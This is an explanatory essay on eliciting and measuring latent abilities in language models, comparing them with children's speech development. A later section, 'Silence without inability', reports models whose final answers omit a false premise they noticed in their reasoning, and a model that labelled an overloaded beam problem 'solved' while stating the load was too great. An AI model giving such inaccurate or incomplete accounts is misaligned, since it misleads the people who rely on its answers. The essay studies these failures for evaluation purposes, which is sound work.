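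Power sampling takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. It needs no answer key, so any improvement must come from the base model's own probabilities. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. But ordinary sampling at a low temperature reached 69.0%, so most of power sampling's gain didn't need the new method. Power sampling beat reinforcement learning on programming problems, though this is less impressive because the trained models had practised only mathematics.

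Later papers made the method faster or more selective. *Power-SMC* (2026) runs 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons. A follow-up also titled *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) makes the cuts where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain, because a different token there is more likely to change the solution.

Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, and found no consistent gain over ordinary sampling. Overall, it did no better than always taking the most probable token. On MATH500 it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning in three models. These results differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared power sampling with sampling at a fairly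 low temperature. But that can't explain the whole difference, because Karan and Du's method still recovered about 60% of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B when measured from their own low-temperature score. The limit on answer length may also have hurt power sampling on the AIME, where the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues then asked which of the trained model's choices the base model was missing. They ran both models side by side on 120 AIME problems. The trained model supplied the next token wherever the two models preferred different ones, and the base model wrote the rest. The table compares this substitution with smaller changes.

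| How Qwen3-4B wrote its answers | Solved at one try |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with its own top choice where the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice where they disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The trained model chose only about 4% of the tokens, but this recovered 90.5% of the gain. The base model can therefore write nearly all of a good solution, though it may have lacked more than a little. These answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model stepped in about 250 times in each, which is too often to credit the base model alone with the solution.

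The effect of "Alright" is also less certain than it looks. Starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied from about 8% to 10% between runs. The "Wait" rule failed more clearly. The trained model often writes "Wait" before it checks its work, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed places made it perform worse, presumably because this interrupted reasoning that was going well.

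With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the trained model 61.4%. This supports Yue and colleagues, although here the base model only matched the trained one. The two models combined reached 67.5%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues don't claim this proves the trained model had new kinds of reasoning, because the combination is a third system and no finite number of attempts can find everything a model might write.

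Other experiments found more than a redistribution of existing success. Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. They had a stronger model write worked solutions to 20 of them, trained the original model on those solutions, and then used reinforcement learning. They did this three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Their procedure also changed which problems the models practised on, so this comparison doesn't show how much the worked solutions contributed.

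A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its chance of success on each attempt is 0.1%, it will fail all 256 attempts in 77% of such tests. So some of the improvement could come from making very rare successes more common. But the worked solutions came from a stronger model, and Cai and colleagues present them as a source of new reasoning patterns, so it would be odd to call the whole procedure elicitation.

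*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the original training had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. Ordinary mathematics and programming tests don't meet the first condition, because models have already seen a lot of both. This explanation fits most of the evidence, and it means there is no general answer to whether reinforcement learning elicits or teaches.

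The dispute is also partly about what it means for an ability to be "in the base model". Yue and colleagues note that even randomly chosen tokens would produce a correct solution given enough attempts. The phrase therefore means little without a stated number of attempts. These experiments also used fairly small models, mostly with 3 to 32 billion weights, and much less training than the leading laboratories can provide. Longer training on harder problems could add more to a model's abilities.

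### Controls against overstating an ability

Lucky guesses are more likely to affect the result when a model gets many attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a single blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, but 256 independent guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right answer. Real guesses are not evenly spread, so the chance for a given problem could be higher or lower. A careful evaluator reports the score expected from guessing with the same number of attempts, $k$, and reads some of the solutions. Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems that a base model had solved. On an easier test, 24 of 25 problems had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On the AIME, 5 of 6 did, after they set aside one unclear case. This is good evidence that most of these rare successes were not lucky guesses, though the AIME sample is tiny.

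Sampling many answers also requires a way to pick the right one. In the work by Chen and colleagues, a model fine-tuned to write short programs solved 37.7% of problems in one attempt. With 100 attempts, at least one program passed the tests for 77.5% of problems. When the researchers instead chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it passed for only 44.5% of problems. The 77.5% figure is relevant when a user can run the tests. Most of that gain disappears when the user can't check the answers, so evaluators should report both 77.5% and 44.5%.

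With fine-tuning, the most useful control is a second model that lacks the ability. Suppose 20 examples raise the tested model's score from 5% to 60%, but raise the comparison model's score only from 5% to 15%. The examples alone can evidently teach about 10 points of the skill, so the tested model's other 45 points probably depend on something it already had. That could be the skill itself, or only related knowledge that makes the skill quicker to learn, so the two models should be as similar as possible in other ways.

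Chen and colleagues ran something close to this control for a different reason. They trained their programming model, Codex, on 100 billion tokens of code, in some cases starting from a model that had already learned ordinary language. Starting from that model made training faster but did not improve the final result. The largest model without the code training solved none of the test problems, while Codex solved 28.8%. That gain does not count as elicitation, because a model that had not first learned ordinary language learned the skill from the same code.

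The amount of training data matters because a few examples can contain only a little information. If a model is trained on 20 translated sentences and then correctly translates thousands of words that weren't in them, it must have learned those words earlier. This argument works well for facts and vocabulary, but less well for general habits, such as checking a sum for double counting, because a few examples might be enough to teach those. Evaluators should therefore report where the examples came from as well as how many there were. Repeating the training with 5, 20 and 100 examples also helps. A score that jumps after five and then stays level suggests an existing ability, while one that climbs steadily suggests learning.

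Held-out tasks, which play no part in the training, show whether a model has done more than memorise. After Zhang, Bao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to ask questions, its rate of asking on AmbigQA, a separate set of ambiguous questions, rose from 1.1% to 16.3%. The rate was about 90% on the kind of request it had practised, so part of the behaviour carried over, but most of it did not. Even when a behaviour carries over, that doesn't show whether the model had the ability before training. The children who practised "l" and "r" in therapy also improved on unpractised words, and they may well have been learning the contrast.

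### Getting it right every time

Elicitation tests usually look for the best that a model can do. People who rely on a model also need to know how often it falls short. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed is

$$\text{pass}^k=p^k$$

A model that is right 97% of the time will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time, if its errors are independent.

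Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested this on 18 models with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four similar ones. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when the score required consistent success across a family, and 100% when one success was enough.

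Combining several small chances of error would produce much of the fall from 97% to 86%, even if models had no special weakness that appears only when they repeat themselves. Kelly and colleagues also built the questions from ones that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so 3% is not an estimate of how often these models fail at easy tasks in general. But the 86% still matters more than the 100% to a developer using a model in an automated process where every step has to work.

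Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual perception than on text. Better elicitation is therefore unlikely to fix every remaining error. Some of the models may lack the visual ability to interpret the pictures correctly.

### A graded way to report results

A claim that a model "has" an ability could refer to a probe's score, one success in 256 attempts, or a correct answer every time. Evaluators could avoid this ambiguity by reporting one of four grades. This scheme is a proposal, not an existing standard.

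| Grade | What the evaluator has found | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe reads the information from the model's activations on new examples | The score of a classifier that sees only the text, and whether changing the activations changes the answer |
| Recognised | The model prefers right answers to wrong ones when it is given both | The score expected from guessing, and how the evaluator chose the wrong answers |
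| Producible with stated help | The model gives the right answer itself after a particular prompt, number of attempts or amount of training | The prompt, the number of attempts, who or what picked the answer, and the number and source of any training examples |
| Reliably produced | The model gives the right answer almost every time in ordinary use, including when the wording changes | The success rate for one attempt and for several in a row |

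An evaluator should test each grade separately, because a model can reach a later grade without reaching an earlier one. ChatGPT, for example, could produce the answer to 7+8 but failed to recognise it.

Gemma's knowledge of who makes the Volvo B58 was at most decodable, because only the probe ranked the right answers first. Qwen3-4B's skill at AIME problems belongs to the third of these grades, and a full report would read: "The model solved 10% of the problems in one attempt and 62% at least once in 256 attempts, with an answer key used to pick out the successes."

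The third grade covers everything from one extra sentence in a prompt to months of training, so it is only useful if evaluators describe all the help they gave. When that help includes training, the grade applies to the trained model. To credit the original model as well, an evaluator would need evidence from before the training, or evidence that a similar model lacking the ability gained much less from the same examples.

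## How far the comparison between children and models holds

A boy who says "fis" for "fish" and a model that gives a wrong answer may both have abilities they don't show. The comparison is useful only if the resemblance goes further, so that a finding about children suggests something to look for in models.

### Part by part

Children and text models differ most in their input. A child can mishear "thick" as "sick", but a text model always receives the two words as different tokens. The infant listening experiments therefore have no counterpart in a model that only reads text. Models that take in pictures or sound are more like children in this respect, since they can misperceive their input.

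The comparison between children and models is closer for stored knowledge, which is also easier to study in a model. Smith had to infer what Amahl had stored from how he sorted his /f/ and /w/ words. Researchers can probe and alter a model's activations.

To turn a stored word into speech, a child needs to know which movements make which sounds. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, looked for a similar step in six language models by comparing what probes could read from their activations with the models' answers. The probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, even when the statements contained "not". Several models still answered poorly until post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. On another task, saying whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers worse on average, although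 probes could separate the two kinds of text well. But simple classifiers given only the words could also separate them, so this result is weaker evidence that the models had computed the answer.

The comparison is weakest for feedback. Children hear their own attempts and notice how adults respond. In the first and longest stage of training, a model gets feedback only on its predictions of text that others wrote. Reinforcement learning is closer to a child's experience, because it rewards the model's own answers. After training, the model's mistakes no longer change its weights.

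| Finding in children | Counterpart in a text model | Weakness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Infants notice a change from "ba" to "pa" | None | Tokens always arrive intact |
| A child points to the right picture | The model prefers the right answer when it sees several | Both can guess |
| A boy rejects an adult's "fis" | The model marks its own wrong answer as wrong | It may reject right answers too |
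| A child makes a covert contrast | Probabilities differ reliably behind two identical answers | A model offers far more numbers to search |
| A child can imitate a sound | The model succeeds after an example | The example may teach the skill |
| Children adjust when a computer alters their voice | The model corrects a change that someone makes to its half-written answer | The model reads its own text exactly |
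| Children differ in how fast they can say "pataka" | None | A model has no muscles to control |
| Hearing runs years ahead of speech | Recognition runs ahead of production during training | Training steps don't correspond to months |

### A gap without a tongue

A child's control of the tongue matures slowly, while a language model reads and writes with the same weights. Poor tongue control may help explain why children say "thick" for "sick", but it doesn't explain all their errors. If it did, there would be little point in comparing children with models. Smolensky also showed that even a single grammar could produce a gap between understanding and speaking.

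Models can also judge language better than they produce it. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, gave 14 models the same material to judge and to complete. In one task, the models chose between words such as "a" and "the" to complete a German sentence, and separately judged whether a finished sentence was appropriate. Guessing would score 50% on either version. Most models did better at judging. The largest gap was 56 percentage points, for Qwen-3-14B, which judged almost perfectly but did slightly worse than chance when it had to choose the word. Because the models only had to choose between two words, difficulty in composing text can't explain the gap.

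The logic task is less convincing, because the judge chose between true and false while the speaker had to supply a colour, which is harder to guess. Correct judgments also didn't reliably predict correct answers on the same items. The relation between listening and speaking was similarly weak in the children Ohberg studied.

A gap between ability and expression can exist without a separate motor system, but this difference between children and models matters more when someone wants to close the gap. A child's tongue control may improve with age, but a fixed model won't improve with time, and it has no equivalent of tongue exercises.

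### Writing without understanding

A child listens for about a year before saying a first word. A model learns by predicting the next token, which is also how it writes, so there is no obvious reason for its understanding to come first. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models acquire the ability to produce expert-looking work without the understanding that a person would need for it. With $g$ for performance at producing answers to a task $t$, and $u$ for performance at understanding them, the hypothesis is

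$$g(\text{human},t)=g(\text{model},t)\;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human},t)-u(\text{model},t)>\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is some reasonably large gap. The claim is about models relative to people. Suppose a person and a model both write acceptable summaries 70% of the time, but the person picks the right summary from a list 95% of the time and the model 80%. The model understands less than the person, as the hypothesis says, yet it is still better at recognising a good summary than at writing one. The hypothesis can therefore be true of a model that resembles the boy with the toy fish.

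One study compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks. On 10 of them, at least one model was better than people at producing answers but worse at choosing the right answer from a list. GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article every time when the wrong ones were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate on both versions. In a second test, the models often made mistakes when answering questions about text they had written.

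The human side of the comparison is weaker. The production scores for people came from reference answers already in the datasets, while other people, recruited online, did the choosing, so the study can't show how closely the two abilities are related in one person. Models also answered questions about their own text, but the researchers assumed people would do well at this and didn't test them. With images, one system drew the pictures and different systems judged them, so the results don't measure a gap within a single model.

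*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about tests. It argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. For example, someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. If a model can pass the same exam while misunderstanding the concept in a way no person would, its understanding is a façade, like a Potemkin village.

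Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. For classifying examples, the paper reports a failure rate of 0.55, double the actual error rate of about 28%.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the result. But there is a good reason for it. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, it gets half of the guesses wrong:

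$$\text{error rate}=\frac{1-k}{2}$$

Doubling the error rate gives $1-k$, the share the model doesn't know. By this measure the models could classify only 45% of examples but produce 60%, the reverse of the usual order in children. But the tasks used different questions and graders, so the 15-point difference is only suggestive. The post also halves the other two rates, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled.

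The post's other objections are stronger. Students do memorise definitions that they can't apply, and Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to people. Some of the material was also open to dispute, such as Reddit posts that experts had labelled for psychological biases.

In the opening example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then seemed to recognise that they didn't. A boy who says "fis" for "fish" but objects when an adult says it does something very similar, and plenty of adults can explain a limerick, write a bad one and know that it is bad. These cases count against the researchers' claim that no human would give GPT-4o's combination of answers.

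A more worrying result is that models contradicted themselves. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time when asked to write an example of a concept and later to judge it. o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, did so less than 2% of the time. But on a broader test, in which models wrote questions, answered them and marked the answers, o3-mini did about as badly as the average model.

Newer models still sometimes produce what they can't reliably judge. In Sieker and Zarrieß's study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right German word, but their accuracy as judges was 14 and 18 points lower, respectively. Laubrock had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write German chat messages and then asked them who had written each one. Whatever the prompt, GPT-5.4 attributed at most 7% of its own messages to an AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. These messages are a hard test because students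 had helped remove whatever sounded artificial.

Production can be ahead of perception in people too, as it was in some Japanese learners of English. Neither ability is always ahead in children or in models, so evaluators need to test both on the same material.

### Watching a model during training

The lag between perception and production in children unfolds over years, while an evaluator usually tests a single finished model. One test can show a gap between two abilities, but not which came first. If the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training, researchers can test those to find out.

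The closest parallel to the lag between children's perception and production of speech comes from image generators. Park, Okawa and colleagues (*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, 2024) trained small models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue circle, which the models had never seen. With an ordinary request, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. When the researchers exaggerated the colour in the request or adjusted the model's activations directly, every run succeeded from about 6,000 steps.

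The researchers then took the part that interprets the request from a fully trained model and put it into earlier checkpoints. With this change, the model could draw the small blue circle from roughly the same early point in training. The ability was already there, but the model hadn't yet learned to connect the request to it. This is similar to the idea that children lack a link between sounds and movements, except that the model's weak link was in interpreting the request, whereas a child who says "fis" already knows which word he wants.

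Language models show a comparable order. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tested whether models could build a missing word form from a stem and an ending that the prompt showed in other combinations. The models could copy the stem and identify each ending's meaning hundreds of billions of training tokens before they ranked the right combination first. But these earlier abilities don't amount to the full skill, and the model may still have to learn how to combine the parts.

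Evaluators usually test a model with fixed weights, but they can avoid this limit by testing checkpoints saved during training. Checkpoints can show the order in which abilities appear, but we can't use a gap of 2,000 training steps to estimate how many months a child might need.

### Silence without inability

The boy with the toy fish was trying to say "fish", but a model that leaves something out may not have been trying to include it, perhaps because nobody asked for it or because its developers trained it to refuse. The closest parallel in children is a lack of motivation to change how they speak.

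*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, notes that omission and inability look identical in the output. To tell them apart, the researchers questioned 22 models about what their replies had left out. Most of the lost marks were for things a model could do correctly when told to but did not prefer to do. Children who mispronounce /s/ seldom correct it that quickly when a therapist tells them to.

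Models that write out their reasoning sometimes leave part of it out of the answer. *RPCBench* (2026) tested seven such models on requests for recommendations based on a false premise. In 27% of the cases where a model noted the false premise in its reasoning, its final answer didn't mention it.

The form of a question can affect even strong models' answers. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave models engineering problems in which a steel beam carried more than it could bear. Opus 5 could calculate the limit precisely, yet it rejected only 1 of 20 overloaded beams when asked for a full set of results. Some of its replies stated that the load was too great but still labelled the problem "solved". When asked only whether a load or speed was possible, it rejected all 40 impossible designs in a new set and none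 of the possible ones.

The full question was somewhat ambiguous because one label had to cover four requested quantities, three of which still had valid answers. Most of the beams were also possible if the model assumed a stronger support. Even so, Opus 5 rejected only one of the six beams that were impossible with either support. Two newer models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, rejected every impossible design in the main tests. An evaluator who saw only Opus 5's full answers would have badly underestimated its judgment.

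A child who says "fis" for "fish" can't yet produce the right sound, even when asked. This limit matters more to the comparison than the fact that a model has no tongue. If a model easily produces the missing behaviour once someone asks for it, the comparison with "fis" doesn't apply.

### Borrowing from developmental psychology

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do with it on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines. For example, babies look longer at an object that seems to float, which suggests they know something about gravity, so they may drop their toys only because their hands are clumsy.

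Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer:

1. Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture can make a program mistake a cat for a dog when people see no difference. When researchers designed changes to fool programs with a simulated retina, the altered cat looked more like a dog to people too.
2. Give people the machine's limits. Some programs label meaningless patterns as objects such as crossword puzzles. People who had to choose from a short list of the same labels tended to agree with the programs.
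3. Fit the task to each. People stop recognising an object abruptly when the visible patch of it gets too small. Programs seemed to decline gradually, until researchers used patches that suited the programs.

One danger is that researchers could excuse any failure as a problem of performance. Firestone answers that fair tests can also confirm a real difference. Chimpanzees can't produce human speech sounds, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, which makes a lack of competence more likely. This answer works best when researchers decide in advance how much help to give, because otherwise they can always propose another prompt.

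*Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (Frank, 2023) also draws on developmental psychology for ways to test models. In a thread that year, Frank argued that researchers should treat chatbots as "non-human subjects", since they can't reproduce a chatbot's answers exactly. This means collecting many responses and using control conditions, as one would with children.

Researchers need controls when they borrow a famous test. LCFI's *Cognitive psychology for AI evaluation* describes a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Several models correctly inferred that someone who read the label without looking inside would expect chocolate. But when the bag was transparent, models failed to infer that the person would see the popcorn. They may have learned the usual answer to this kind of story without learning to reason about what people believe.

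Critics go further and say that researchers shouldn't give models human tests at all. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* contrasts models' success on the bar exam with GPT-3's nonsensical plans for moving gumballs between two bowls, a problem that children solve easily. Those models are long out of date, but a test that predicts what else a child can do may still predict something different, or nothing, about a model.

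Critics can also judge models against an inflated picture of human ability, a mistake that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". *The Generative AI Paradox* and Mancoridis and colleagues can both be criticized for this, because they assumed human abilities that they could have measured.

Researchers studying language models therefore have better reason to borrow the methods of child speech research than its conclusions. Easier versions of a task, unfamiliar material and proper controls are useful for testing a model whether or not it resembles a child. But a child's developmental stage does not predict what a model will learn next.

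### Three predictions

If the comparison is more than a loose resemblance, some wrong answers should contain a covert contrast. Suppose a model says "yes" both to "A robin is a bird" and to "A robin is not a bird", with probabilities of 90% and 70%. The difference in log odds is

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}-\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 1.35$$

so the "not" has moved the model towards the right answer without changing what it says. One pair proves little, because almost any change of wording alters the probabilities. The shift has to go in the right direction across many pairs, on a measure that the researcher chose beforehand.

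There is already some evidence for this. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that early checkpoints of the OLMo2 models were sensitive to negation while still often answering negated prompts wrongly. Tyler's finding that children with covert contrasts progressed faster in therapy suggests a stronger prediction. Given the same fine-tuning, a model should learn faster on the kinds of question where its wrong answers contain a contrast. If it learns just as fast where there is none, covert contrasts in models have little practical significance.

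During training, models should also recognise right answers before they can produce them, when tested on the same questions and after correcting for guessing. If a checkpoint picks the right one of two answers 80% of the time and writes the right answer 50% of the time, it recognises about 60% and guesses the rest, so recognition is ahead by 10 points rather than 30. The prediction fails if, on most tasks, production improves first or the two improve together. That could easily happen, since models are trained to produce text from the start.

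The third prediction is that training a model only to judge answers will improve its own answers mainly on tasks it used to judge badly. This is based on Jamieson and Rvachew's small 1992 study, in which listening practice helped only the children who heard a contrast poorly and then learned to hear it. A comparison model should get the same training with shuffled labels, because any training changes the weights a model writes with. The prediction fails if the model learns to judge well but writes no better, or if it improves just as much on tasks it could already judge.
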